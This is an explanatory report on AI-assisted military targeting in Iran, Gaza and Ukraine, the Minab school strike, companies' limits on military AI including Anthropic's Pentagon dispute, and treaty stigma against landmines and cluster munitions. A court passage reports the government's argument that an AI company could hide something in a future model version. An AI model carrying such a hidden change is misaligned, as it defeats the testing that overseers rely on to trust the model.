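Guidance software spread slowly in Ukraine at first, mostly for technical reasons. By Bondar's figures, the country bought about 10,000 drones with AI in 2024, out of roughly two million. Cheap computers struggled to recognise targets in bad light or at a distance, and a simple drone cost a few hundred dollars. As the hardware improved, purchases grew. In 2025 the American-German company Auterion agreed to supply 33,000 guidance kits, more than three times the previous year's total. Legitimacy costs can hardly explain the slow start, since the public was raising money for more drones.

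### Iran: how much the software did

The American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, which ran from 28 February to early April 2026, offers the fullest official confirmation of AI-assisted targeting so far. Senior officials said the military relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the software lets a planner assemble a strike by clicking and dragging in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

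Accounts differ on what Claude, the Anthropic model inside Maven, contributed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The accounts may differ partly in wording, because a point of interest becomes a target once an officer approves it.

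People who argue that AI mattered usually point to the pace of the bombing. The table below combines figures from Airwars with those in *The Sound of Explosions Did Not Stop* (2026), a report by Human Rights Activists in Iran and Airwars. The last column is the number of recorded deaths divided by the number of targets over about the same period.

| Campaign | Targets a day | Civilian deaths recorded | Deaths per target |
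|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, from October 2023 | about 478 | more than 6,000 in the first month | about 0.4 |
| Lebanon, first day, September 2024 | 1,600 | at least 271 | about 0.17 |
| American strikes in Yemen, 2025 | just under 20 | at least 258 in 52 days | about 0.25 |
| Iran, from February 2026 | about 1,000 in the first four days | at least 1,443 by 23 March | below 0.2 |

The ratio for Iran is the least certain. It counts deaths from both American and Israeli strikes but only the 8,000 targets that the United States had claimed, which pushes it up. Investigators must also have missed many deaths because internet traffic in Iran had fallen to about 1 percent of normal, which pushes it down. Still, the slowest campaign in the table, in Yemen, seems to have killed more civilians per target than the two fastest. Civilian deaths per target probably depend more on how crowded the area is,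 how large the bombs are and how many deaths commanders will accept than on how fast software produces targets, though speed raises the total by adding strikes.

The pace of the strikes is also weaker evidence of AI's influence than it seems. Airwars infers from the pace that AI was probably adding targets to the American list. But the first strikes followed weeks or months of planning, and a large force with a long list can bomb quickly without AI. According to Airwars, the American-led coalition took six months to hit 3,000 targets in Iraq and Syria from 2014. That coalition was chasing small groups of fighters, however, while Iran had bases, factories and air defences whose positions had been known for years.

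Amnesty International USA cites Iranian official figures of 2,362 civilians killed by 7 April, including 383 children. Nobody has established how many of them died because software proposed the target. Human Rights Activists in Iran and its partners say AI's precise role is unclear, as does Chatham House.

### The school in Minab

Most of the argument about AI in this war has concerned a missile attack on the first morning that hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three missiles striking in rapid succession and identifies a Tomahawk cruise missile. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* puts the death toll between 157 and 168, and reports that Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger.

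The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016, Air Force Times reports, and the school had its own website. According to The Decoder's summary of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, an intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but nobody had connected that tool to the official database from which the US military draws its targets. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Semafor adds that reviewers who did not compare old and new satellite photographs would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

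American officials told The New York Times that the mistake was unlikely to have come from new technology and was probably ordinary human error. They had an interest in saying so, since the military depends on Maven. But the history of the 2019 note supports them, and the error had been in a database for a decade, so it can be explained without AI. A Ukrainian drone manufacturer interviewed in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) also thought that AI was not the main problem.

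The software may still have contributed to the deaths. A program that assembles strikes in minutes from an old database passes on its errors just as fast, and leaves people less time to check when a photograph was taken. American doctrine includes an optional check on the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone did one for Minab. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He blamed the decline of targeting as a profession, and said that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people to do the work. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Hegseth had also cut by 90 percent the teams that help commanders list schools and other protected sites.

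### Inquiries, bills and a new command

Within two weeks, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth. According to Common Dreams, they asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. This was the quickest challenge to a targeting system in any of the three wars. The signatories had some power over the Pentagon's budget, though their party was in the minority.

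Official answers about the strike on a school in Iran have come slowly. In March, a preliminary military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible. In July, members of Congress demanded the full results (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That month, The Jerusalem Post cited a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed a separate review of the intelligence (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). A 24 July letter to Hegseth, published by Sen. Tim Kaine's office (2026), asked how a school ended up on lists of "verified targets" drawn up before the war.

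In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in strikes on a school in Minab and a sports complex in Lamerd on the same day. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the missiles had hit the school building they were aimed at. The US military denies responsibility for Lamerd. The State Department dismissed the findings, noting that the United States had left the Human Rights Council, which appointed the mission. The Pentagon had still not released its own findings.

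Congress has done more to draft rules for AI targeting software than to establish what the software did. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill, which would extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to systems that recommend targets, weapons or plans. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change" and linked it to the use of AI in Iran. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Mark Kelly added a provision in the Senate to keep humans in authority over lethal force. House Armed Services Committee Democrats also list a provision that would require the Pentagon to report on the Minab inquiry. Congress had not finished the bill by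 the start of December 2026, so none of these provisions was yet in force.

Meanwhile, the military expanded its use of AI. In March, while the Minab inquiry was under way, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which secures long-term funding. Hudson, a critic of the decision, writes that the system had supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. In October Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials are already working to a timetable for it.

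Some targeting specialists even saw the school strike as a reason to use more AI. They told the *Los Angeles Times* that software could compare the military's target list with public sources such as Google Maps and flag a school for a person to check. Such a search would probably have caught the error. People angry about the deaths could reasonably conclude that the military needs better software, whereas AI would carry a legitimacy cost only if their anger turned them against its use.

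### Where the blame settled

Governments withheld weapons from Israel over hunger in Gaza, the treatment of detainees and a planned offensive, but Israel kept using its targeting software. Ukraine, an outnumbered defender, received donations and foreign money for drones that would probably have caused far more unease in an offensive war. Lawmakers focused directly on the AI tool only in the Iran case, where the evidence pointed mainly to people and an old database. Reputational damage depended on the deaths and the cause being fought for. The software itself drew suspicion, which has so far produced draft rules.

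The German decisions come closest to a controlled comparison. Within a year, Germany paid for AI-guided drones for the war in Ukraine and restricted ordinary weapons for the war in Gaza. Its objection clearly did not depend on AI, but the comparison cannot show whether the deaths in Gaza or the aims of the offensive mattered more to the German government, because both were different in Ukraine.

Measuring blame for the tool alone would require a proven machine error in a war that the audience otherwise supports. Such proof may be hard to get. According to Human Rights Activists in Iran and its partners, an American military spokesperson has said that it may not be possible to trace afterwards whether a given strike used AI. If the military cannot tell which targets the software proposed, neither the public nor commanders can determine whether it was to blame for a particular death.

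## Companies that limit military uses of their AI

A company knows when it has sold a machine that proposes targets, but the public can rarely tell whether one proposed a given target. The company can refuse a sale, let a contract lapse or switch off a service without waiting for proof of what caused a particular death.

Some companies limit military uses of their AI out of conviction, and others do so under pressure from employees or customers. The few engineers who can build advanced AI can easily find other jobs, so managers have reason to listen when they object. Customers may avoid a firm that they associate with spying or killing. Companies weigh these pressures against the money they would earn from military work and the risk of angering a government.

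When a supplier refuses to let the military use its product, the government's loss depends mostly on who else sells something similar. In the first section's inequality, the refusal raises the legitimacy cost L by the expense of switching, plus whatever the military cannot do until the replacement works as well as the original. If a rival can deliver an equally good product before the old contract ends, the government loses very little, even if the refusal was sincere.

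### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google supplied software that picked out objects such as vehicles in the footage. Most of Google's staff learned of the work only in early 2018. That April more than 3,000 of them signed a letter saying that the company should not be "in the business of war", and about a dozen later resigned. On 1 June managers told staff that Google would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019. A week later the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised that Google would not design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

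The protest succeeded partly because giving in cost Google little revenue. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million, and Google's parent company had taken in more than $100 billion the year before. Leaked emails showed that managers hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year, which would still have been less than half a percent of revenue.

When Google withdrew from Maven, the Pentagon had nine months to find other suppliers. Palantir took over much of the work, and Amazon and Microsoft won subcontracts worth about $50 million. Any delay was too short for outsiders to see. The withdrawal changed who built the system but did not stop it, and Maven went on to support nearly all the American strikes on Iran in 2026.

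Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Like Obama's rules on drone strikes, the pledge applied only to people who had the power to revoke it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. The new principles still promise human oversight and respect for international law. Employees had less influence by then. Google had fired about 50 of them in April 2024 after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its AI platform for military staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

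### Microsoft and the recorded phone calls

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, kept recordings of a huge number of Palestinians' phone calls in Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft servers in Europe. Officers told the reporters that the recordings had helped the army prepare air strikes. Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company hired outside lawyers to investigate, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services that a unit of Israel's defence ministry was using.

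More than a year of employee protests against Microsoft's Israeli contracts had not produced this result, and the company had fired several of the protesters. In May 2025 it said a review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The newspaper investigation gave it specific claims to check against its business records, and Smith credited the Guardian's reporting. A cloud company does not normally read what its customers store, so, like the public, it may depend on leaks to learn of uses it would object to.

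Unit 8200 had several weeks to prepare for Microsoft's cut-off. The Guardian reported that the unit seemed to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official said the cut-off had not damaged the army's capabilities. Officials have an incentive to say that, but the claim is plausible because several companies sell cloud storage. Microsoft continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. The unit probably lost some time and money, but the decision did not restrict the army's own targeting software.

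### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic was in a stronger position than Google or Microsoft because the Pentagon depended on Claude for classified work. The military had used Claude since 2024 under a policy that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance while those limits were in force and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

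That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law had not foreseen. He also argued that removing the limits would betray the purpose for which he and others had founded the company.

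The Pentagon wanted four AI laboratories to give it the same freedom, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). American law and policy already restrict autonomous weapons and surveillance, and officials thought a private company should not add its own restrictions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of critical software creates uncertainty for commanders if it keeps control over lawful uses. As an example, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders told him in a December 2025 meeting that the military would have to call the company for permission if it needed an exception during an operation.

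Michael's example shows why a commander might distrust such a contract, but Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means to block it. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic's limits did not cover AI-assisted targeting, so they allowed the work Claude did within Maven during the war with Iran.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or use emergency powers to force the company to provide Claude without limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military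 contractor could do any business with the company.

### A poll two days before the ban

On 25 February the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults online about the dispute, with a margin of error of 2 points. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, commissioned the poll and reported the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). ITIF receives money from technology companies, so it had some interest in the results.

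| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision before lethal force | 79% agree |
| AI weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement | 54% very concerned |
| AI-controlled weapons | 21% would develop and deploy them, 49% would only research them, 13% oppose even research |
| Companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as surveillance or autonomous weapons | 53%, against 29% who would require full access for the military |

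Support for deploying AI-controlled weapons is lower in this survey than in any of the four American polls from 2013 to 2025. This may be because the question let people choose research without deployment, which about half did. Fifty-four percent were very concerned about weapons that fire by themselves, but respondents rated six uses of AI, including misinformation and online tracking, and between 53 and 56 percent were very concerned about each. That looks more like general unease about AI than particular concern about autonomous weapons.

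The public sided weakly with the company. Among people aware of the dispute, 50 percent thought that penalising Anthropic was government overreach and 35 percent thought it necessary for national security, but 56 percent of all respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Republicans who were aware of it leaned the other way, with 44 percent calling a penalty necessary and 39 percent calling it overreach. The Republican administration therefore had little to fear from its own voters, and two days later it went much further than the threats respondents had been asked about.

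### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March under two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in separate courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Both | Anthropic sues |
| 26 March | California | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the ban and one designation |
| 8 April | Washington, D.C. | Appeals judges refuse to suspend the other designation |
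| 27 August | California | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | Washington, D.C. | The appeals judges uphold the other designation by 2 to 1 |
| 13 October | Washington, D.C. | Anthropic asks for a rehearing by the full court |

Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. Hegseth's announcement had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The officials also had not acted as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security a few days before he declared Anthropic a threat to it. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract that "we are very close here". The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without criticising it publicly.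 Lin answered that the Pentagon had praised the company for two years while the same limits applied, and had raised no such risk until the dispute became public.

The appeals court in Washington considered a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the AI-disputes blog Bot Mutiny, quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for regarding Claude as a national-security risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the two judges in the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a danger.

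The courts disagree partly over what an AI supplier can do after delivery. Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government stopped claiming otherwise during the California case. It argued instead that the company could hide something in the next version. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it and had not explained why those tests would miss such a change. But AI models are hard to inspect, and judges usually defer to the military on such questions, especially in wartime. The government's argument, however, applies to every AI company. By the time of Lin's ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models, which left its distrust of Anthropic as the only reason to treat the company differently.

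Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the appeals ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the petition when Morse (2026) published *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* on 20 November. He expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

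Even if Anthropic won, the Pentagon would not have to accept its limits. Lin wrote that the military is free to choose its AI supplier, and her order did not require it to use Claude. The lawsuits concern how harshly a government may treat a company that refuses to lift such limits.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The military probably had access to Claude throughout the bombing of Iran, which began the day after Trump's ban and ended in early April. On 17 March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic tools in use there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

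Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. In early March the Pentagon set a 180-day deadline to stop using Anthropic's tools, and it expired at the start of September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying on 10 September that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched "months ago". On 5 October, Prensa Libre reported in *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC article, that the Pentagon had stopped using the tools, about a month late.

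Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, much faster. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said that replacing Claude had no operational impact, according to *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026). Both men have a stake in these claims, and nobody has published a comparison. The government still seems to have wanted Anthropic's models. The National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began using the company's new Mythos model in April, according to news reports that Lin cites.

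On the evidence so far, the Pentagon lost seven months of staff time and some money, but it has not acknowledged losing any capability. Anthropic risked far more. Its executives estimated that the full set of penalties would remove 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from military contractors and similar clients, and cut its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers asked whether it was safe to keep working with the company, and one partner moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei pointed out that the company's revenue and valuation had only grown since it took its stand. He was speaking on the day of the ban, before the penalties could have had much effect, and Lin's injunction then blocked most of them.

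Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of AI companies warned that such treatment would discourage experts from discussing the dangers of the technology. When Google left Project Maven in 2018, it lost only a small contract. After February 2026, a company that refuses the Pentagon may also lose customers who have nothing to do with the military.

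Public anger forced OpenAI to amend its agreement with the Pentagon, according to NPR's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). OpenAI said that it had sought protections similar to Anthropic's, but customers and its own staff objected to the deal. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Scientific American describes the additions as the same surveillance safeguards that Anthropic had wanted, so the Pentagon accepted something close to one of the limits it had rejected from Anthropic. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal message, for which he later apologised. How much the safeguards restrain the military depends on contract terms that outsiders cannot enforce.

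The Pentagon is also trying to become less dependent on any one company. Michael called its reliance on a single model a mistake and now wants several suppliers at once. If soldiers can switch between ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, the military can turn to another model the same day a company objects. Suppliers could then seriously hinder the military only by refusing together, but in 2026 OpenAI signed its deal within hours of Anthropic's ban.

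## Landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers: what stigma achieved

Governments, unlike the AI companies, have acted together against three weapons. They outlawed lasers built to blind people in 1995, antipersonnel landmines in 1997, and cluster munitions, which are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter small bomblets over a wide area, in 2008. Campaigners had worked to attach a stigma to each one, meaning a shared judgement that a type of weapon is unacceptable whatever its military use. Critics of the wars in Gaza and Iran mostly condemned particular deaths, and a government can answer them by promising to take more care, but that promise does not satisfy people who object to the weapon itself.

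### How a weapon becomes unacceptable

Campaigners begin by naming a category of weapon that people can picture. In 1992 six charities and human rights groups, including Human Rights Watch, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. They focused on antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near, and then documented the victims. Surgeons and deminers from Cambodia, Afghanistan and Angola described farmers and children who had lost legs years after the fighting ended. In January 1997 Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through a partly cleared Angolan minefield in front of television cameras.

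The next step was to find governments willing to lead. The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) was the obvious forum, but its members decide by consensus, so one state can block a text. In 1996 they agreed only to tighten the rules on mines. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited willing states to sign a complete ban within about a year, and 122 did so in December 1997. Norway took the same route with cluster munitions after a 2006 CCW conference failed to agree on negotiations. As middle powers with diplomatic influence but modest armies, Canada and Norway gave up less by renouncing these weapons than the United States or Russia would have.

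The political scientist Richard Price, who studied the mine campaign in the 1990s, argued that it had reversed the burden of proof, so that governments had to explain in public why they still needed mines and campaigners no longer had to justify a ban. Annual reports that name every user and producer, and yearly votes at the United Nations, keep up that pressure on states outside the treaties. Human Rights Watch (2025) called on governments to "reinforce the stigma" against cluster munitions by condemning each new use.

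| | Blinding lasers | Antipersonnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the agreement | 1995 | 1997 | 2008 |
| Negotiated in the CCW | Yes | No | No |
| Members now | about 110 | 162 | 112 |
| United States, Russia and China | All members | None a member | None a member |
| What members may not do | Use or transfer | Use, make, stockpile or transfer | Use, make, stockpile or transfer |
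| Members that have left | None | Five | One |

### Blinding lasers: a ban before the victims

Governments banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely, so campaigners had few victims to show. From 1989 onwards, the ICRC brought together eye specialists, lawyers and military officers to establish how sudden, incurable blindness affects people. In the spring of 1995, Human Rights Watch published details of American laser weapon programmes, while a Chinese state company was offering a portable blinding laser at arms fairs. The United States had resisted a ban, but on 1 September its defense secretary, William Perry, renounced lasers designed to blind permanently, and in October the Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that the army had been preparing to buy.

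CCW members adopted the protocol that same month. It does not forbid production, but there has been no well-documented case since then of an army using a laser built to blind people permanently. North Korea, which never joined, reportedly pointed a laser at American helicopters in 2003 without injuring the crews.

The timing is consistent with a legitimacy cost, since a government dropped a weapon within months of the publicity. But the sacrifice was small, because a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him, and every army feared that its own pilots would be blinded. The protocol also let armies keep the lasers they valued most, which measure distances, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily. The case therefore shows that stigma can stop a weapon of modest value, but campaigners against autonomous weapons need it to stop more valuable ones.

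### Mines: a ban that changed some outsiders

The Mine Ban Treaty required more of its members, because armies already owned huge numbers of antipersonnel mines. Members have destroyed more than 55 million of them. More than 50 countries once made these mines, and by 2024 only about a dozen still did or reserved the right to. Open trade in them between governments almost disappeared.

The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, arguing that it needed mines to defend South Korea, but for decades it behaved much like a member. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that it used antipersonnel mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, produced no new ones, and transferred none until 2024. The 2003 invasion of Iraq allows a rough comparison with cluster munitions. American and British forces fired cluster munitions containing around two million bomblets but used no antipersonnel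 mines. Campaigners had stigmatised mines by then but had not yet won a ban on cluster munitions. Part of the difference, however, is that an army advancing on Baghdad has little use for a weapon that mainly holds ground.

Stigma had much less effect on governments that do not fear criticism. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports new use of mines by Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, all outside the treaty, and by armed groups in a dozen countries. Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, which Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) calls the highest annual total since 2020. Myanmar, where the army and its opponents both lay mines, had 1,891 casualties. Syria had 1,602, as people returned to homes near old minefields after the war. The total is a poor measure of the treaty's effect because mines can kill people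 decades after they are laid.

### Cluster munitions: members comply, the rest keep producing

Members of the cluster convention have an almost perfect record. Mines Action Canada (2026), a campaign group, reports no confirmed case of a state using, producing or transferring cluster munitions after joining. Cluster munitions were used in Mali, a member, in May 2026, but investigators have not established who used them. Forty-two members have destroyed their declared stocks, which held 179 million bomblets. Global Issues' *Ukraine records highest toll from cluster munitions for third year running* (2025) reports that 18 countries have stopped production.

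The convention also affected an American manufacturer, although the United States had never joined. In 2016 Textron, the last company making cluster munitions in the country, said it would stop. It told investors that the political environment had made it hard to get approval for foreign sales. A few months earlier the White House had suspended transfers to Saudi Arabia, whose forces had used Textron's weapons in Yemen. The legitimacy cost reached Textron through the government's export decisions.

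That effect is now fading. Eighteen countries still make cluster munitions or reserve the right to, and none of them has joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Israel announced in 2020 that its last manufacturer had stopped making them, but in September 2025 it signed a three-year contract to make them for the United States. Iran fired them at Israel in 2026, Thailand used them against Cambodia in 2025, and both sides use them in Ukraine. According to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), 138 states voted for the annual UN resolution supporting the convention in December 2025, including 25 non-members. Only Russia and the United States voted against it, the United States for the first time.

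### American weapons for Ukraine

In July 2023 President Biden agreed to send Ukraine cluster munitions because it was running short of ordinary shells. He had to waive a law that restricts exports of those that leave many unexploded bomblets. Neither the United States nor Ukraine belongs to the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Britain, Canada and Spain, which do, restated their opposition. The stigma made the decision embarrassing, but none of the three withheld help from Washington or Kyiv.

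The mines that Biden sent in November and December 2024 did more damage to the rules, since Ukraine belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty and may not acquire them. His administration called the transfer a "limited exception" to its policy and wanted the mines to slow Russian infantry advancing on foot. The mines were designed to deactivate after a set time, but the treaty bans those too. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension and does not let a country leave during an armed conflict. The other members rejected the announcement that December, but they could do little more than ask Ukraine to keep talking to them.

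An order then ended American restraint, much as one had ended the rules on drone strikes. In a memo of 2 December 2025, Hegseth cancelled Biden's 2022 policy on mines, dropped its geographic limits and let commanders decide when to use mines that deactivate themselves. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to move nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine through private companies, one of them in Bulgaria, which is a member of the convention banning cluster munitions.

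### Six exits in a year

Lithuania's parliament voted almost unanimously in July 2024 to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. No state had ever left a treaty of this kind. The defence minister argued that a country preparing to defend itself should not announce which weapons it would refuse to use, particularly when Russia was using them.

Twelve days later, ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the mine treaty, and Finland followed in April. They said the Russian threat had grown since the invasion of Ukraine and their armies needed every option. According to Handicap International's *Faktenblatt Landminen* (2025), the exits became final on 27 December 2025 for the three Baltic states, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland.

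The five states that left the mine treaty (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) all border Russia, Belarus or both. The threat they face explains which states left better than any change in attitudes to mines does. The pattern also suggests that treaty membership partly reflects how much a state needs the weapon. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined the cluster convention, and Finland and Poland joined the mine treaty only in 2012, long after most of Europe. Members' compliance is weaker evidence for stigma if the states that most wanted a weapon stayed out from the start.

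Norway also borders Russia but has kept both treaties. Its foreign minister warned that withdrawals would weaken the stigma and make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use mines again. But Norway faces a different military problem from Finland, because its border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and lies in the Arctic, while Finland's is more than 1,300 kilometres long. Norway also has a reputation to protect as a sponsor of such treaties.

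The five faced few consequences for leaving. The remaining members expressed "regret" in their final report in December 2025, and New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too mild. Some delegations said they understood the security concerns. In the first section's inequality, the threat raised the military benefit of mines and also lowered the legitimacy cost of wanting them, because it won the five sympathy.

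The treaty still slows these countries down because it removed mines they would now need. Finland destroyed about a million after joining. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce new ones, which takes time and money they would have saved by staying out of the treaty. The Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon joined in the same period, but none of them borders Russia.

### How much the weapon itself matters to Americans

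If a weapon is stigmatized, people should dislike it even when it kills no more people than another weapon. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, tested this with a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a choice at once. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 American adults to imagine that Japan was in conflict with China and Russia, and that the United States might bomb a factory supplying the enemy's warships.

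Each person judged ten pairs of possible strikes. For each strike, a computer randomly chose the target country, one of six weapons, a 65 or 95 percent chance of success, and whether the attack would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people. People rated each strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval) and then picked one from each pair. Because these features were random, any clear difference between the average ratings of cluster and conventional strikes comes from the weapon.

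The researchers estimate how much each feature adds to or subtracts from a rating. Adding those estimates together gives the following ratings for strikes on a Russian factory.

| Weapon | Chance of success | People killed | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 65% | some | 2.84 |
| Cluster | 65% | some | 2.60 |
| Cluster | 95% | some | 2.78 |
| Conventional | 65% | many | 2.51 |
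| Conventional | 65% | a massive amount | 2.27 |
| Nuclear | 95% | some | 2.11 |

The first two strikes differ only in the weapon, so the 0.24-point gap between them is the penalty for using cluster munitions. Raising the chance of success to 95 percent recovers 0.18 points, about three quarters of the penalty. People deduct more, 0.33 points, when a conventional strike kills "many" instead of "some". The penalty for nuclear weapons is 0.91 points, so large that people prefer a conventional strike that kills a massive number and may well fail to a nuclear strike that kills some and will probably succeed.

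Americans are mildly averse to cluster munitions, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. That is roughly twice the difference that Alparone and colleagues found in Europe between drones and paratroopers. Fewer than a third of the Americans strongly supported a ban on cluster munitions, while more than two thirds strongly supported bans on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. When Biden approved sending the weapons to Ukraine six months later, he had little to fear from voters. Such mild public aversion also cannot explain why Textron stopped producing cluster munitions. That decision owed more to officials and members of Congress who followed the subject closely.

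Some of the 0.24-point penalty may not reflect stigma. The survey fixed how many people the attack would kill, but cluster munitions also leave unexploded bomblets that kill farmers and children later. Respondents had read a short description of each weapon, and anyone who counted those later deaths was judging the weapon by its consequences. The sample also came from a country outside the convention, and a sample from a member such as Norway might show a larger penalty.

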